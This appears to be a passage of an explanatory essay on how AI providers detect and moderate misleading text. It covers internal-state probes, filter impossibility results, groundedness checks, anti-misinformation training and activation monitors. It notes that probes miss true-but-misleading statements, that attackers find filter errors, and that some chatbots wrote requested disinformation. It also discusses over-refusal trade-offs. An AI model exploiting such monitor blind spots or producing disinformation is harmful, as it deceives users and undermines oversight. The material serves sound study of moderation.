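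*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) limits its probes to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model itself represents as false, and excludes misleading but true statements. The probes work well on knowing falsehoods and can detect some lies that are impossible to identify from the text alone. But if the first company's survey figure is accurate, a model could write the whole advertisement without stating a knowing falsehood, so the probes would have nothing to detect.

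## Could better classifiers catch misleading text, and what else could?

Better classifiers would catch more misleading text, but there are rules no program can enforce perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves which rules these are. An imperfect filter can still be useful, and several other methods use information that the text alone doesn't contain.

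### When is a perfect filter possible?

In the theorem, a policy is a set of forbidden texts, and a perfect filter blocks every text in the set and passes all others. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text and in a finite number of steps, whether that text is forbidden. For a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

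Half of the proof is simple. If an algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given output, a filter can run it on each output and block the forbidden ones.

For the other half, suppose there is a perfect filter, which takes a prompt and an output and always gives the right verdict. To find out whether a particular text is forbidden, a program can try every combination of prompt and random seed (a value that fixes the model's random choices) until the model writes that text. The search always ends because the model can produce any text. The program then runs the filter on the prompt and the text. This procedure is an algorithm that decides the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, no perfect filter exists.

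If a policy is undecidable, no filter can classify every text correctly. Every filter for such a policy makes infinitely many mistakes, because a finite number could in principle be fixed with a list of corrections. A filter that lets no forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

A program can enforce a ban on certain phrases by searching the text for them, but no program can correctly decide for every statement whether it is false, even if the statements are only about whole numbers. A program can reject "2 + 2 = 5", but a sentence such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" covers infinitely many cases, so checking them one by one would never confirm it. Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 implies that no program can list all the true sentences of arithmetic without also listing false ones. A perfect filter for false arithmetic would make such a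 list possible, because a program could go through every sentence and list the ones that passed.

The theorem doesn't show how often a filter will be wrong in ordinary use, because even infinitely many texts can together make up a tiny share of what a model writes. Suppose a finite list of texts covers 99.9% of a model's output. A filter that passes the permitted texts on the list and blocks everything else would never let a forbidden text through, and would wrongly block at most 0.1% of outputs. Amer and colleagues show that such a filter exists for any policy and any error rate above zero. But they give no general way to build one, because that requires knowing which texts on the list are permitted.

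Real products also limit the length of an answer, so they can't produce every text and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In principle, a perfect filter for such a product exists as an enormous table that lists a verdict for every possible answer. But for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right table for every length limit.

A low average error rate is less reassuring when some users are looking for the errors. Suppose one use in 1,000 is by an attacker, who gets a forbidden text past the filter 20% of the time and does $5,000 of damage each time. The expected loss from attacks, averaged over all uses, is 0.001 × 0.2 × $5,000 = $1 per use, even if the filter makes no errors for other users.

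The theorem leaves out another problem with misleading text. The two sleep-supplement advertisements have identical wording, but only one misleads, so no fixed set of forbidden texts can classify both correctly.

### Checking an answer against supplied sources

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer groundedness checks, which compare an answer with documents the developer supplies. A hospital could use one to check that a summary agrees with a patient's records.

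Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that checks each sentence of an answer against sources and counts it as supported only if the sources support all of it. In one example, the sources name Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as the stars of *Titanic*. The answer says in one sentence that James Cameron directed the film and in another that it starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. Only the first sentence is supported, so the answer scores 0.54, roughly the share of its claims that the sources support. The service also returns the supporting passages so a reader can check them.

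AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check that scores grounding and relevance separately. If a user asks for the capital of Japan and the model replies that London is the capital of the UK, the reply may be fully supported by the source but irrelevant to the question. Any new information counts as ungrounded, even if it's true. The basic version also lowers the score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, while a newer version allows more of both.

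Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes an optional feature that rewrites unsupported text. If an answer gives an interest rate of 5% and the source gives 4.5%, the service changes the answer to 4.5%. If the source were out of date, the feature could replace a correct figure with a wrong one, so Microsoft tells developers to keep their sources accurate and current.

These checks could catch an invented statistic, but they're less suited to detecting omissions. Suppose the source for the supplement advertisement is a survey in which 18 of 20 customers slept better and 5 felt drowsy the next morning (invented figures). By the services' definitions, the likely verdicts are:

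| Text | Supported by the survey? | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| "Nine in ten customers slept better." | Yes | Yes, because it omits the drowsiness |
| "Nine in ten customers slept better, but a quarter felt drowsy the next morning." | Yes | Much less so |
| "Every customer slept better." | No | Yes |
| "Don't drive if you feel drowsy." | No | No |

A developer could add a check in the other direction, which lists the important facts in the source and looks for them in the answer. It would catch the answer's failure to mention drowsiness, but only if the company included that result in the source and the program classified it as important.

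None of the three guides gives an accuracy figure, so developers need to test the checks on their own documents. Results also depend on where the sources come from. When Khan and colleagues used web search to check claims, their system wrote fewer false articles but also refused to write many true ones.

### Training models to reject false claims

Another approach is to train a model to challenge false claims by itself. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose a method they call immunization, which trains the model on a small number of false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction.

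The idea is that misinformation has recognisable habits of language as well as wrong facts. The paper lists six:

- vague attributions such as "some experts believe"
- false presuppositions
- invented citations
- emotional language in place of evidence
- fringe views presented as equally credible
- events placed close together in time to suggest that one caused the other

A model that learned these patterns might resist a false claim it had never seen.

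The researchers mixed 1,611 fact-checked false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs, and trained four small open models. On 200 false claims that the models hadn't seen, the average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. They also varied the share of false claims in the training data for one model, Mistral 7B:

| Share of false claims in training | False claims rejected | Score on truthfulness test | Score on general-knowledge test |
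|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%. At 20%, the model rejected only slightly more false claims than at 10%, and it scored 3.2 points lower on general knowledge than the untrained model.

The researchers trained a model only on health claims to see whether it would also learn to reject false claims about other subjects. It rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% about science and 61.8% about politics. The paper doesn't give the model's rejection rate for each subject before training, so we can't tell how much the training helped with science and politics.

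The rejection test also contained only false claims, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. The rising truthfulness scores make it unlikely that these models rejected everything, but they don't show how the models treat true claims that sound doubtful. Models could wrongly reject such claims because honest writers use some of the same patterns as misleading ones. For example, "some experts believe" can be an evasion or an accurate description of a divided field. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that too much of this training could make a model refuse legitimate questions about vaccines, but they leave that trade-off for later work. A better test would pair each false claim with a true one in the same style.

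The paper doesn't report separate results for questions with false presuppositions, either. Training of this kind could plausibly help with them, because models often go along with an assumption, such as the one about 5G towers, that they would reject if asked about it directly. It would help less with a rumour that started after training. The researchers suggest regular "booster" training for new claims, but that can't happen until fact-checkers have investigated them.

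### Reading a model's internal states

A monitor could also look for signs of harm in a model's activations before the harm appears in the text. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for replies that sound polite or supportive but give dangerous advice. It computes three scores after each token:

- *f* is higher when harmful text seems likely to begin soon.
- *c* is higher when the reply resembles safe, supportive help.
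- *r* is higher when the activations have moved in an unsafe direction since the prompt.

The monitor combines them as:

score = *f* − *αc* + *βr*

The developer chooses *α* and *β*, which set how much the second and third scores count. Suppose both are 1 and a reply about self-harm has *f* = 2, *c* = 3 and *r* = 0.5. The combined score is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5. Without *c*, the evidence of support, the score would be 2.5, and the monitor might interrupt a reply that was helping someone. Like Anthropic's probe, the monitor uses a running average of its scores.

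The researchers trained it mainly on openly harmful text and tested it on two datasets of less obvious harm, DiaSafety (conversations) and Harmful Advice. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Monitor | AUROC on DiaSafety | AUROC on Harmful Advice | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERIC, reading Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 0.683 | 0.822 | 79.4% |
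| WildGuard | 0.686 | 0.678 | 216.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.490 | 0.371 | 158.7% |

The delays for WildGuard and ShieldGemma come from running them again after every eight tokens. AERIC is clearly faster, but it is only slightly more accurate than Qwen3Guard, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. On Harmful Advice, recognising good help made AERIC considerably more accurate. Its AUROC was 0.687 without the second and third scores, and adding the second raised it to 0.843.

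False alarms could still be a serious problem. In another test, the researchers set AERIC's threshold to flag at most 10% of safe examples in a separate calibration set. AERIC then raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64.4% of a set of harmful requests. If 1% of real conversations were harmful and both rates held, about 94% of the alarms would be false. The paper presents AERIC as a warning signal and leaves open what a product should do when it gets one.

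These tests cover harmful conversations and advice, not misleading factual text. If nobody tells the model that the supplement causes drowsiness, its activations can't reveal the omission. If its instructions do mention the drowsiness, a probe trained on suitable examples might detect it when the model leaves this out. Anthropic's self-assessment detected harms that were missing from its training data, but that experiment covered cyberattacks and financial fraud.

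### Choosing which claims to check

No fact-checking team can investigate every doubtful statement, so it has to decide which ones matter most. *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), based on interviews with 23 professional fact-checkers, found that they considered possible harm but usually set priorities case by case. A more systematic method comes from Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a visiting researcher at the University of Westminster. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, describes three questions to ask about a claim:

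1. Would it give people who believed it a substantially false understanding?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?
3. Do those people have the ability and motivation to act on it, now or after hearing it repeatedly?

Harm here means an injury that others can verify, such as illness, violence or financial loss. A false belief or a moment of anger isn't enough. There must also be evidence that similar claims have caused such harm before.

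How many people must believe a misleading claim before it causes harm depends on the type of harm. Many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, which falsely claimed that a paedophile network was holding children in a Washington pizza restaurant, but an attack on the restaurant took only one of them. A damaging consumer boycott would take thousands of people.

The method suits misleading text better than an ordinary fact-check because it starts with the reader's understanding. A claim counts as substantially false if its facts are correct but distorted or taken out of context in a way that misleads. But a news report that names the wrong type of aircraft in a crash may still give readers an accurate picture of what happened.

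Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, applied the method for the UK AI Security Institute. They examined 112 items that were, or might have been, AI-generated and that Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. Fabricated government announcements were common, such as one about a £750 fine for using heating after 9pm. Fact-checkers considered 14 points about each item, including how false it was, who saw it and whether it fitted a wider false story.

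They found that 46 items could cause or contribute to a specific harm, while the other 66 had little or no potential to do so:

| Main reason for little or no potential harm | Items |
|---|---|
| The item was only slightly inaccurate | 17 |
| The topic was inconsequential | 19 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| Believers lacked the ability or motivation to act | 6 |

A service that blocked every false item in this set would therefore have blocked more harmless items than potentially harmful ones. The proportions may differ elsewhere, because Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking. Only two of the items were chatbot text, so the study is also weak evidence about chatbot answers.

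The harm ratings are predictions, and Cunliffe-Jones says independent researchers still need to compare them with what happens. Different people may also rate the same claim differently. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* describes a 2024 trial on 100 false claims. Outside researchers found that the method helped fact-checkers focus on consequential claims but was challenging to apply consistently. The UK study had a reviewer check the team's ratings for consistency.

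An AI provider would have to adapt the method because it can't see how far a text spreads after a user copies it. For private answers, what a single reader might do would matter more, since even one bus driver who believes the supplement advertisement could cause an accident.

### Should providers moderate misleading content at all?

Supporters of moderation can point to specific harms from false claims. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research on false claims about a polio vaccination campaign in Nigeria, on HIV patients in Tanzania who took their medication less reliably while seeking a healer's cure, and on mob violence in India linked to WhatsApp messages. These cases show that false claims can cause harm, but not how much AI adds to it. AI does seem to be involved in a growing share of false claims. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of Full Fact's checks in the study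 period, up from 8% a year earlier.

Supporters can also argue that the existing categories are arbitrary, because a service that flags an insult but passes a dangerous medical claim has chosen which harms matter. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) notes that fixed categories and limited labelled data restrict what moderation classifiers can detect, especially when harm is subtle.

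Opponents can cite research finding that misinformation creates false beliefs but has little effect on behaviour. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also describe work suggesting that alarm about misinformation can reduce confidence in democracy and increase support for restricting speech. Much misleading speech is lawful, including one-sided political argument, and people often disagree about what is misleading. Even Raza and colleagues, who want models to reject falsehoods, accept that what counts as misinformation is sometimes contested.

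False alarms can also be dangerous. Amer and colleagues argue that a filter may withhold a warning, a remedy or the argument that would expose a mistake in the filter's rules. They present this as a possibility rather than something they have observed, but it means blocking more text isn't automatically safer.

Supporters' best reply is that a provider can limit a new rule to claims that are clearly false and likely to cause serious harm, which would leave most political argument alone. Opponents can answer that good models often handle the clearest cases already. ChatGPT and Claude refused every request for well-known health disinformation in the 2025 test, so for those products the rule might mainly affect claims that are harder to judge. This answer is weaker for Grok and Meta AI, which wrote much of the disinformation testers requested.

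The free-speech objection also depends on whose words are at issue. It's strong when a moderation endpoint removes a person's post, and fairly strong when a model refuses to help someone argue for an unpopular view. It's much weaker when a chatbot answers a factual question, because correcting the chatbot's own answer doesn't silence anyone.

Instead of blocking a flagged text, a provider can add a note with a source. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 texts, of which 100 are misleading, and blocking an honest text does 1 unit of harm to its writer. Blocking all 1,000 stops the 100 misleading texts but does 900 units of harm to honest writers, or 9 for each misleading text stopped. Suppose a note does only 0.05 units of harm to an honest writer and prevents half of the harm from a misleading text. Adding notes to all 1,000 then does 45 units of harm to honest writers and prevents as much harm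 as blocking 50 misleading texts, or 0.9 units for each. These figures are invented, but they show why a classifier too inaccurate for blocking could still be useful for adding notes. Blocking would make more sense for a false claim that could kill someone before they read the note.

Whichever response a provider chooses, Amer and colleagues recommend that it state which errors it will tolerate, how often, under what conditions of use and against what kind of attacker. They also recommend that it state who can review mistakes. For health advertisements, for example, a provider could aim to miss at most 10% of misleading claims and flag at most 1% of honest ones on a public test set, and have a pharmacist review appeals.
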